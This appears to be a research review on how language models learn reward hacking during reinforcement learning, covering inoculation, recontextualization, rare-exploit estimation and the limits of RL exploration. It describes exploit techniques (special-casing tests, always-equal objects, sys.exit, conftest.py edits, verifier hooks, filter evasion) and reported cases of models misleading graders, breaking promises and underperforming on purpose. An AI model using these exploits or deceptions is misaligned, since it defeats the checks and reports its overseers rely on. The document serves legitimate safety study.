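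Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts a model's behavior in general and also shifts it specifically in contexts like those in training. Inoculation reduces the general shift but leaves much of the contextual one. On this view, the instruction can affect both what the model learns and when it acts on what it learned, and the balance between these effects varies between experiments.

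Fine-tuning may cause less misalignment when the model writes its own training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they tested it with the same instruction, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, but only 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including the reasoning behind the training answers also lowered the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. The reasoning presumably noted that the user wanted a wrong answer, which repeated the innocent explanation just before each wrong answer.

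This could explain a difference that *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out. General permission to hack worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on special-cased programs needed instructions that described special-casing quite specifically. In reinforcement learning, the model sees the permission before it decides to hack, and can reason about what the permission covers. Permission added to a finished answer played no part in producing it. When Anthropic added permission to completed episodes and fine-tuned models on them, the models still became misaligned, especially when tested as agents.

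### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

In recontextualization, the trainer samples answers with a prompt that discourages an exploit, then trains the model as if it had given those answers to a prompt that permits the exploit. This reverses the experiment in which Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner sampled honest answers under an instruction to special-case, trained the model on them without that instruction, and got more special-casing. They and six co-authors report in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) that the new method, without fixing the flawed graders, kept models from learning to special-case incorrect tests, overwrite evaluation functions, flatter users or write for the grader at the expense of quality.

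This could work because the push toward a rare exploit depends on how often it appears in the sampled answers. Suppose a neutral prompt produces the exploit 10% of the time and a discouraging one 1% of the time. By the earlier formula for exploits that compete with honest attempts, sampling with the discouraging prompt cuts the push to about a ninth. The remaining push applies to the model's behavior under the permissive prompt, but the next batch of answers is sampled with the discouraging one. Training can therefore make the exploit more common in later batches only if what the model learns under the permissive prompt carries over to the discouraging one.

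So the method applies the exploration argument by making the exploit rarer in the samples that reward can act on. This depends on the discouraging prompt actually reducing exploits, and naming a forbidden topic can backfire, as it seems to have done when models told not to write about metals learned to write "silver" sooner. The model will also still produce some exploits despite the instruction, and the permissive prompt then presents them as something the user allowed. If the inoculation experiments are a guide, that should limit how far the exploits spread, though more reliably when the model has seen the permission before it answers.

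## Accidental first exploits and deliberate later ones

The reply to the exploration argument assumes that reward for something similar first strengthens the idea of exploiting, and that the model then acts on that idea. But a model can also write an exploit without intending to. If its first exploits are accidental, the idea may start to influence its behavior only after reward has begun to reinforce them.

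### Two routes to a reward

The two tests for the median function expected 2 for the list [3, 1, 2] and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. A model that confuses the median with the mean would write this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The function passes both tests because the mean and the median of each list happen to be equal, but for [10, 20, 90] it returns 40 instead of 20. This is an accidental exploit, in which ordinary reasoning about the task happens to produce code that earns reward without doing the task. In a deliberate exploit, the model first reasons about the grader, perhaps noticing that there are only two tests, and then writes code that takes advantage of this.

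Both exploits earn the same reward, but the model learns different things from them because the update also reinforces the reasoning that came before the code. Rewarding the first exploit reinforces a confusion about medians, while rewarding the second reinforces looking for weaknesses in tests, which could earn reward on many other problems.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* draws a similar contrast between generations of AI. Older systems found exploits mostly through random exploration, while recent language models often reason about how people evaluate them. A single model might also shift from accidental exploits to deliberate ones during training.

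Accidental and deliberate exploits are hard to tell apart. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) relies on two signs that an exploit is deliberate: the model acknowledges the rules in its reasoning before breaking them, and a model that has hacked once in an attempt almost always does so again. The second sign is weaker, since a model that finds a working trick by accident could repeat it without having planned the first use.

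A model can also exploit a task without mentioning the exploit in its reasoning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, describes the two models mentioned earlier that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. GPT-OSS 120B usually announced that it would cheat. Kimi K2.5 never did, though in one attempt it built a Python module's name from two pieces to get past a filter against hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls such unstated hacking implicit reward hacking and tries to detect it by measuring reasoning effort.

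### Estimating exploits that are too rare to count

In 2026, EleutherAI tried to detect that a model was learning an exploit before the exploit became common. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 types of exploit and tested it on other types. It used an enlarged version of its set of programming problems, in which every prompt hints at a flaw in the verifier, and kept only the problems that DeepSeek's V3 had failed to solve. At a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), it sampled up to 64 attempts per problem and counted the exploits.

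Counting stops working when an exploit is too rare to appear in the sample. EleutherAI therefore also used importance sampling, which makes a rare event common on purpose and then corrects for having done so:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of the model, called the donor, on problems followed directly by exploiting solutions, with no reasoning in between.
2. Let the donor solve the problems with reasoning. It still exploited the verifier in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed that it meant to.
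3. Give the first few words of that reasoning to the model under study, as if it had started that way itself, and let it finish.
4. Count the exploits, but weight each one by how much less likely the model under study was to write that opening than the donor was.

For m attempts on one problem, the estimated rate is

    p̂ = (1/m) · Σᵢ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the opening of attempt i, p is its probability under the model under study, q is its probability under the donor, and Eᵢ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. Suppose every opening is 10,000 times likelier to come from the donor. Each exploit then counts as 0.0001 of an exploit. If 40 of 1,000 attempts end in one, the estimated rate is 4 in a million, and finding a single such exploit by ordinary sampling would take 250,000 attempts on average.

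The estimates were far too low early in training:

| Checkpoint | Counted exploit rate | Estimated exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |

At the first three checkpoints in the table, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude below the counted rate. They reached that rate only once exploits were common enough to count directly. The impossible figure of 140% shows how noisy the method is.

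The formula is correct on average, so the problem is which openings the donor supplies. The donor often mentions exploiting within its first few words. Suppose most real exploits follow an opening such as "We need to sort the list", which the donor writes once in a million attempts. A sample of a few thousand openings will almost certainly miss it and the exploits that follow it.

### Exploits with no mention of exploiting

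EleutherAI searched the reasoning that led to the exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass", and concluded that the early exploits looked accidental and the later ones deliberate. At checkpoint 6, 75% of the exploits had no such word in their reasoning, though there were only four exploits. The figure was 62.5% of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15 and 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. The median position of the first such word also moved earlier over these checkpoints, from 99% of the way through the reasoning to 74% and then 41%.

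This counts against the simplest version of the reply, in which a rare exploit becomes common because the model thinks of it more often and acts on the idea. Most of the early exploits apparently didn't involve the idea, and look more like the chance discoveries that the exploration argument describes.

However, the elicitation distance was short. At the first checkpoint, supplying five words of the donor's reasoning made the model exploit the verifier in 4.1% of attempts, about 140 times the usual rate. Supplying 100 words raised this to 18.6%. Even so, most of the model's first exploits did not come from this kind of reasoning.

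Some of these exploits may be less accidental than they look. A model could write "the verifier passes in the expected output, so return that" without using any word on the list. EleutherAI also excluded from its main analyses two exploit types that bad code can trigger by itself, expecting the other eight to require reasoning about the flaw. One of those eight accounted for one of the two exploits at the first checkpoint, and it works only if the program contains the comment `BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK`, which nobody writes by accident. The comment probably came from the disguised hint in the prompt. A model that mistook the hint for an instruction would exploit the verifier while trying to do what the user asked. Such accidents should be rarer in ordinary training, where prompts contain fewer of these hints.

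### Why the estimates still predicted something

The estimates missed most of the early exploits, but their trend over the first few checkpoints helped predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. EleutherAI scored each predictor by the chance that it ranked a type that later exceeded 10% above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The slope of the estimates scored 0.90 at the earliest cutoff and 1.00 at the next. Openings written by Claude scored 0.27 and 0.52, and the probability of example exploits without any reasoning scored 0.50 and 0.45.

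The trend may have been useful because importance sampling was tracking exploits with exploit-related words, which were rare at first but increased much faster than the others. Multiplying the word counts by the exploit rates gives a rough rate for each kind. Between checkpoints 15 and 44, exploits with these words rose from about 0.17% of attempts to 5.5%, a factor of 33. Exploits without them rose from about 0.28% to 1.1%, a factor of four.

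The prediction task was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Six cases were positive and ten were negative. Eight of the negatives came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish models that were learning to exploit from models that weren't. The overall estimate also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while real exploits became more common, so a perfect score is probably due in large part to the wide gap between the two groups.

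A larger limitation is that all the training was supervised. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to use the exploits in its training examples, even if it would never have sampled them otherwise, so the study can't show which exploits a model would have found through reinforcement learning.

### Reward can select an exploit without any reasoning

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied first exploits during reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates.

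In all 12 main runs where a pattern took hold, the first to take hold had the highest product of the model's production rate and the judge's acceptance rate. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of these runs, and the one the model produced most often came first in only two. Patterns with twice the product took hold in about half the time. These results help explain why Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine when hacking takes over, since a pattern the model often produces won't spread if the grader seldom accepts it.

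This prediction doesn't require the model to know why "{" works. It is also consistent with the exploration argument about rare behavior. The original model produced any of the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and none became common unless Lyu and colleagues first added the patterns to the fine-tuning data.

In several runs, another pattern replaced the first, and in each case the judge accepted the new one more often. While exploits are rare, a pattern is reinforced mainly because it appears often. Once most attempts use the same exploit, only a more reliable one can beat the average reward.

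### From believing an exploit to admitting it

Beigi and colleagues saw understanding and hacking develop together in one reinforcement learning setup. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming contest problems with an incomplete set of tests. The prompts contained only the problem, without hints, but three tricks could fool the tests: an object that compares equal to everything, an early `sys.exit`, and an altered `conftest.py`.

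At each checkpoint, the team showed the model the same programs and asked the three questions described earlier. Two other models scored the answers. With a threshold of 0.25 for each skill, self-assessment (judging whether a program is correct) appeared at about step 27, grader modeling (predicting what the tests would accept) at step 47, and exploit reasoning (explaining how a program could pass the tests without doing the task) at step 103. Sustained hacking, which the team defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

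The model was already producing some exploits well before step 164, so the idea may not have come before the behavior. In an example from step 40, it writes a class whose objects are equal to anything, explains that this ensures "equality with the target", and treats the solution as correct. By step 80 it expresses doubt that this counts as a solution. At step 140 it states that the code doesn't sort the list, predicts that the tests will accept it anyway, and submits it.

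The model's judgments of a fixed set of exploits changed in the same way, and because the programs stayed the same, the change must have been in the model. At step 40, it defended 82% of the exploits as correct solutions and admitted that 11% were wrong. At step 200, it defended 14% and admitted that 74% were wrong.

The example from step 40 is neither clearly accidental nor clearly deliberate. The model considers the comparison with the expected answer, so it isn't reasoning only about the task, but it doesn't recognize the trick as cheating. Knowing how a mechanism works and recognizing it as an exploit are apparently separate steps.

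Self-assessment could appear at step 27 while the model was still defending most exploits at step 40 because, under the scoring instructions, a clear, well-argued judgment about whether a program was correct earned high marks even if it was wrong. The other two questions were leading, since they told the model about a "limited proxy evaluator" and asked how a program could get past it. A good answer is better evidence of what the model can work out when someone raises the subject than of what it considers while solving a problem. About a third of the exploit reasoning that the questions brought out was missing from the model's reasoning during training.

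Still, the answers helped to predict hacking. Beigi and colleagues calculated a combined score, the share of exploits for which all three answers scored at least 4 out of 5. Checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of attempts but had a high combined score were hacking in 37% of attempts 20 steps later. Checkpoints that started at 15–30% but had a low combined score were hacking in 25% of attempts after the same interval. High-scoring checkpoints probably also came later in training, though, which may explain some of the difference.

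### Removing the directions and changing the reward

To test whether this understanding contributes to hacking, the team found a direction in the model's activations for each of the three skills and removed all three. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or a direction connected with success at coding. Accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%. But the model wrote fewer partly correct programs that passed the incomplete tests, and more programs that failed them outright. The directions therefore seem to affect how the model writes for a test in general, including when it attempts the problem honestly. They also come from step 200, when hacking was common, so the result doesn't show that the first exploits depended on them.

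The team also made copies of the model at about step 180 and continued training each with a different reward:

| New reward | Hacking afterwards | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three tricks blocked | The remaining trick reached 49–61% of attempts | Not given |
| All three tricks blocked | Not given | About 73% |
| Complete tests | Fell from 40% to 3% | About 73% |
| Random numbers | 4–7% | Fell from 74% to about 15% |

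When only one trick remained, the model got better at explaining it 12 to 17 steps before using it more. This suggests that understanding can help a model switch exploits. Ordinary reinforcement may also have contributed, because the model was already hacking and only that trick still earned reward.

After 80 steps with complete tests, the team brought back the flawed ones, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps. This second climb started at 3%, so a fair comparison would use the number of steps the original run took to go from 3% to 25%, not its full 164.

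Unlike complete tests, random reward lowered the score as well as the hacking. Beigi and colleagues think that any consistent reward preserves the understanding, while random reward lets it decay. Random updates might also have made the model worse at answering such questions generally.

### A two-stage account

EleutherAI found that exploits appeared before reasoning about them, while Beigi and colleagues found that such reasoning appeared before sustained hacking. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two teams looked at different exploit rates. EleutherAI's mostly accidental exploits came from checkpoints where the exploit rate was below 1%, whereas Beigi and colleagues counted hacking as starting when the rate reached 25%. GPT-OSS passed 25% somewhere between checkpoints 44 and 76, and by checkpoint 44 five-sixths of its exploits already came with exploit-related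 words. So in both studies, reasoning about exploits was common before exploits were.

A two-stage account would fit both accidental and deliberate exploits. In the first stage, the model occasionally writes code that exploits the grader while trying to solve the task, because it makes a mistake, misreads a hint or takes a trick for a solution. Reward then reinforces that code. In the second stage, the model distinguishes what the grader checks from what the task requires, and looks for exploits on purpose. Hacking becomes common mainly in this second stage.

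The evidence that accidental exploits come before deliberate ones is reasonably good, but no study has tracked both stages in one model using the same measure. The studies also used different models and training methods, and EleutherAI found that GPT-OSS adopts new exploits without being asked more readily than Qwen.

Wu and Tang provide some independent support from reinforcement learning. Their models tried to rewrite the tests and failed before they succeeded, and this sequence appeared with all five random seeds for both models. The first attempts are roughly what a programmer who had misunderstood the request might write. But activation along a direction for awareness of being evaluated rose only moderately in one model and hardly at all in the other, which fits poorly with the second stage. The shortcut direction may still include some modeling of graders, because some of the sentences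 Wu and Tang used to find it describe gaming a metric or an evaluator.

How the first stage would lead to the second is conjecture. Selection could do part of the work, as it did among Lyu and colleagues' patterns. Suppose a fraction d of attempts involve deliberate exploit reasoning and earn an average reward of s, while the rest earn r. By the same reasoning as for other behaviors, the push on the log-odds of deliberate reasoning is

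    d(1 − d)(s − r)

If deliberate attempts succeed half the time and other attempts a fifth of the time, this is 0.3 · d(1 − d), so deliberate reasoning spreads once it is reasonably common. But when d is close to zero, reward barely increases it. The exploration argument therefore applies to the reasoning as well as the exploit, and something has to make the reasoning common enough for reward to reinforce it.

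Accidental exploits could do that through transfer. They share code with deliberate ones, so they would be the rewarded neighbor that the reply's third premise requires, and no trainer would have to design them. This would work only if reinforcing an exploit that the model believes is correct made the model think more about graders. Neither study tested this.

Grader modeling may also grow without any exploits to start it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3. The model reasoned more and more about reward, graders and oversight, and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase, and the rate of successful reward hacking across the training environments stayed very low. A model might therefore learn to think about graders because this also helps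 with honest work, for instance when it considers what hidden tests might check. The second stage would then depend much less on the first.

Hacking can also become dominant without the second stage. The exploits in Lyu and colleagues' runs needed no understanding of the judge, and their model was small. When Beigi and colleagues trained a coding model of the same size, it reached a combined score of only 10% and hacked in 8% of attempts. A model with 7 billion weights scored 62% and hacked in 48%. Among larger models, greater understanding didn't always come with more hacking. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest combined score in that comparison, at 82%, but hacked no more than the 7-billion-weight model.

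If the account is right, how a model first finds an exploit depends heavily on the kind of exploit. A wrong function can pass two weak tests by luck, but some exploits take several steps that make no sense as part of an honest solution. In EleutherAI's study, four types of exploit did not appear in ordinary sampling until checkpoint 25, and these were generally the more complicated ones. One involved installing a debugging hook that reads the expected answers out of the verifier while it runs. A model will seldom write something like that by accident, so its first example would probably have to be deliberate.

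## Extreme strategies that are familiar as ideas but hard to carry out

Any large language model can describe taking over the system that assigns reward, because people have written stories about it for decades, but doing it would take far more than the few lines of code needed to special-case a test. The reply to the exploration argument is only about how familiar a strategy is as an idea, so it leaves out two conditions. The model must be able to carry out the strategy (the execution condition), and an attempt must earn reward within the episode (the payoff condition). An episode is the stretch of activity that the trainer scores as one rollout.

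### When an attempt pays

Suppose attempts at some strategy earn a reward of 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, while other rollouts earn r on average. As with deliberate reasoning about exploits, the attempts' own reward makes them more common only if s exceeds r. If a model solves 20% of its problems honestly and its attempts to take over the grader work once in 1,000 tries, it earns more reward by not trying to take over. Reward for milder exploits may keep making such attempts more likely through transfer, but the failed attempts sampled during training make them less likely again.

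A penalty of c for failing raises the bar. An attempt then pays only if

    s > (r + c) / (1 + c)

If r is 0.2 and the penalty is as large as the reward, the attempt has to work more than 60% of the time. But that is an average success rate, and a model that can tell in advance when an attempt will work could learn to try only then.

Learning depends on the number of successes, not the number of tries. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that their count of winning groups predicted learning across learning rates, optimizers, variants of GRPO and model sizes. In their text game, 35 winning groups gave even odds of learning. If a takeover works once in 1,000 attempts, getting that many winning groups would take about 35,000 attempts.

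A rollout's update depends on that rollout's own reward, so if a model spends one rollout gaining access that raises reward only in later ones, training does not reinforce that work. A complete and lasting takeover would even stop the learning, because the weights stop changing once every rollout gets the maximum reward.

### Four strategies compared

The entries below are judgments from the evidence so far, except for the one measured rate.

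| Strategy | Behavioral distance | Elicitation distance | Conceptual distance from rewarded work | Can the model carry it out? | Does it pay within the episode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing a test | Large on easy problems, smaller on hard ones | One sentence | Small | Nearly always | Yes |
| Overwriting a grader | One rollout in 1,100 for Qwen3-4B | A hint about the loophole | Fairly small | Only if the grader is within reach | Yes |
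| Misleading a human grader | Small for flattery, larger for planned deception | One sentence | Small | Depends on what the person can check | Yes, if the person scores that answer |
| Seizing control of the reward system | Probably very large | Short for a plan, long for a success | Unclear | Usually only through many difficult steps | Often only in later episodes |

How easily a model can overwrite a grader depends heavily on the setup. Qwen3-4B did it in two lines of code because Python ran the model's version of the test function. If the grader had run on a machine the model couldn't write to, those lines would have done nothing, although the idea would have been just as familiar.

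Misleading a person probably needs the least exploration of the four. A person who rates an answer without checking it thoroughly will sometimes reward a confident mistake, even if the model didn't intend to deceive anyone. Misleading answers also resemble behavior that is often rewarded, since clear and persuasive writing earns good ratings when the content is right. Planned deception is harder because the model has to predict which flaws the person would notice, and an expert with plenty of time will notice more.

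A prompt can easily get a model to produce a plan for seizing control of the reward system, but that doesn't mean the plan would work. Elicitation distance usually combines the ability to produce a plan with the ability to carry it out, but the two differ here. Anthropic's experiment on reward tampering removed most of the difficulty of carrying out the plan by placing a copy of the reward code where the model could edit it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a model's disposition to tamper, but weak evidence about whether it could take control of a reward system without such easy access to the code.

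### Where training stalls

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that limited exploration still binds when success takes skill. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, then trained the model on 256 of them, with or without easier problems mixed in:

| Training problems | Success rate per attempt on the hard problems | Hard problems solved within 16 attempts |
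|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.4% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard, some with the start of a human solution | 15.5% | 42.5% |

The stall is only partial. Failing 128 times is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, and at the measured average of 0.57%, one pass through the problems with eight rollouts each would produce about 12 successes for training to reward.

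Adding easy problems to the training set made results on the hard ones worse, which counts against the idea that transfer will solve the exploration problem. Part of the drop may be due to lack of practice, because hard problems make up only a fifth of the mix when it includes 1,000 easy ones. But Qu and colleagues also trained on a single hard problem together with a single easy one. Learning sped up slightly when the easy problem was closely related to the hard one, judging by the base model's embeddings of the two texts. It slowed substantially when the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one but about as difficult as the related easy problem. So relatedness mattered in the way the transfer view predicts, but the benefit was small.

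In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model openings of correct solutions, varying their length to see where the difficulty lies. On the five problems they plotted, success stayed near zero until the opening reached a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. A model trained only on problems with such openings also got better at the same problems without them. Something similar could happen with exploits. If a few careless training environments do the hard part for the model, for instance by leaving the grader's files open, it might learn the rest of the exploit there and then try it in other environments.

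### Whether reinforcement learning outgrows the base model

These results bear on a wider debate over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, argued for the second view. They prove that if the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) gives a correct solution a probability of exactly zero, training on the model's own samples can't discover it. They acknowledge that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so they add a second theorem about very unlikely outputs. It caps the probability of such an output after training, based on the KL divergence δ between the trained model and the base model. Without extra exploration, the cap is at least √(2δ), which reaches 1 when δ is half a nat, so beyond that point the cap excludes nothing.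 Making a one-in-a-million exploit happen half the time takes 6.2 nats, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Their experiments are stronger evidence. They compared a model with 1.5 billion weights to a version that had been through unusually long reinforcement learning, allowing each up to 8,192 attempts per problem. On two sets of math problems, the trained model solved three that the base model never did, but failed on 48 that the base model had solved. On factual and science questions, with 2,048 attempts, it gained 13 and lost 48. But on a few kinds of puzzle, the base model struggled however often it tried, while the trained model solved nearly everything.

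Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute what such losses mean. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise that chance and only narrows the range of answers. In their main run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Despite that decline, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, the share solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's. All of those updates came from failed attempts, which earned −1 with no average subtracted, so the model improved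 by becoming less likely to repeat answers it had tried.

Another weakness of counting solved problems, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out, is that a model can hit the right answer by accident if it gets enough attempts. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The base model in *The Invisible Leash* solved 26 of 30 problems from the 2024 competition with that many attempts at each. It can't have been guessing evenly across all the numbers, because it would then have been very unlikely to miss four problems, but some of its successes may have been luck.

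Other work suggests that the answer depends on the task. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school math problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for information. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the original had failed 64 times, and failed one that the original had solved. This result is suggestive, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

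Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide stronger evidence that training can expand the strategies a model finds. After reinforcement learning on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. It first got better at the individual steps and then combined them into reusable shortcuts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) also argues that models can discover new strategies during training, citing long plateaus that end in sudden success. That pattern is weak evidence, because it also appears when a model learns a rare behavior by sampling alone.

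In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues still described the question as open in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, but the two sides now disagree about less than they did. On familiar kinds of mathematics, ordinary training mostly makes rare correct answers common, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats discovery as a separate problem that needs its own methods. When a task combines steps the model can already do, training sometimes produces solutions that the base model practically never samples. Whether these solutions count as new depends partly on the definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts an ability as absent if exhaustive sampling doesn't reveal it, even when the model can do each step separately.

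### Why a short exploit is different from a hard solution

Models rarely special-case a program because they rarely try to, and they nearly always succeed when asked. Asking a model to solve a hard math problem changes little, because it was already trying and its attempts usually fail. Transfer of a disposition can only raise how often a model tries. If a takeover would work one time in a billion, a model that attempted one in every rollout would still almost never succeed.

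Long strategies are also rare because the model must get every step right. If a strategy takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the whole strategy succeeds about six times in ten million. If practice raises each step to 95%, it succeeds 13% of the time, about 200,000 times as often. The practice need not involve cheating. A model could learn the steps from honest work on servers and networks, and separately acquire a readiness to exploit graders from small hacks like special-casing. A developer who looked only for a series of increasingly serious exploits would miss both the honest practice and the effect of the small hacks.

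So stepping stones matter more for extreme strategies than for short ones, but some stepping stones may look like ordinary competence. That is hard to reconcile with the hopeful version of the exploration argument, in which developers find the series of stepping stones and interrupt it.

Disposition and skill are hard to separate completely, even in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base begin every answer with "Alright", the usual first word of the version trained with reinforcement learning. This change raised its accuracy on competition problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from that training. Some of the model's failures evidently came from how it approached the problems rather than from a lack of ability.

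### Reward-seeking over the course of training

A general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards would matter most, because a model with that tendency would not have to discover each exploit separately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured this tendency during the training of o3. They took four checkpoints from a run without safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on documents in which the grader prefers, say, single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the two copies' behavior shows whose preference the model follows.

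On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the difference changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and small or mixed on the other two.

The team also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it then needed to finish its task.

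| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior.

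For the reply, it is striking that the model got its belief from documents and had learned nothing about these invented preferences from reward. This resembles what the LessWrong commenter predicted in 2022, but it doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, points out that a model might also please the grader to protect some other goal, and that the study's measure can't tell the two apart.

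Learning to reward hack made both models follow the grader more, but by different amounts. On one matter of coding style, the gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS 120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Neither model had to take control of anything to follow the grader. The paper suggests that, in the extreme case, a reward-seeking model might try to take over the reward process, but the experiments did not test this.

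Disclosures from 2026 are more relevant to the execution condition. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. The model had the highest cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in that setup. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then tried to mislead a human grader by handing in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Agents can therefore already carry out multi-step plans that go beyond their instructions. In both cases, though, the agent sought a better result on the task at hand and did not take control of the process that assigns reward. The disclosures also don't establish how training produced the behavior, so we can't tell from them whether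 transfer was responsible.

### Whether restraint spreads too

An optimist could respond that if rewarding one exploit makes related exploits more likely, penalizing one should make them less likely, and honest examples should generalize in the same way. The inner product that describes transfer supports this. A developer also doesn't have to catch every exploit. The earlier inequality applies with s as the chance that an exploit goes unnoticed, so if honest work earns 0.2 and the penalty equals the reward for an exploit, catching 40% of exploits is enough to remove the average advantage of exploiting.

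Several earlier results fit this view. Correct health advice nearly removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, training against flattery made reward tampering less common, and stories about well-behaved AIs improved answers even on questions the stories didn't cover. The losses that Wu and colleagues counted also support it, since they suggest that training can make rare behavior even less common without anyone penalizing it.

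Other results are less encouraging. The stories' effect faded when OpenAI tested models as agents. Honest solutions made special-casing more common in Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's experiment. Penalties delayed but did not stop Wu and Tang's models from rewriting tests.

Training a model to avoid exploits has its own exploration problem, because a penalty acts only on exploits that the model produces and the grader catches. The penalty has less effect as an exploit becomes rarer, and it can't act directly on a takeover that never occurs in training. Exploits that go unnoticed still earn reward, so a capable model might learn which ones get caught instead of giving up exploits altogether.

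Reward-seeking makes this more likely. A model that follows the grader will behave well wherever it expects the grader to check, leaving nothing there for training to correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites earlier work in which training against deception generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time once it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the model's restraint had generalized.

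A model that has been successfully restrained from hacking usually still knows how to do it. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, for example, hacking resumed soon after the flawed grader was reintroduced. Training had increased the behavioral distance but left the elicitation distance short. Removing the knowledge would be difficult because a model needs most of it for honest programming.

Developers can also make these exploits harder to carry out, whatever the model has learned. If the grader runs where the model can't alter it, attempts to alter it fail and earn less reward than honest work, so ordinary training discourages them. This isolation is less effective at stopping a model from misleading a person, because the person has to read what the model writes.
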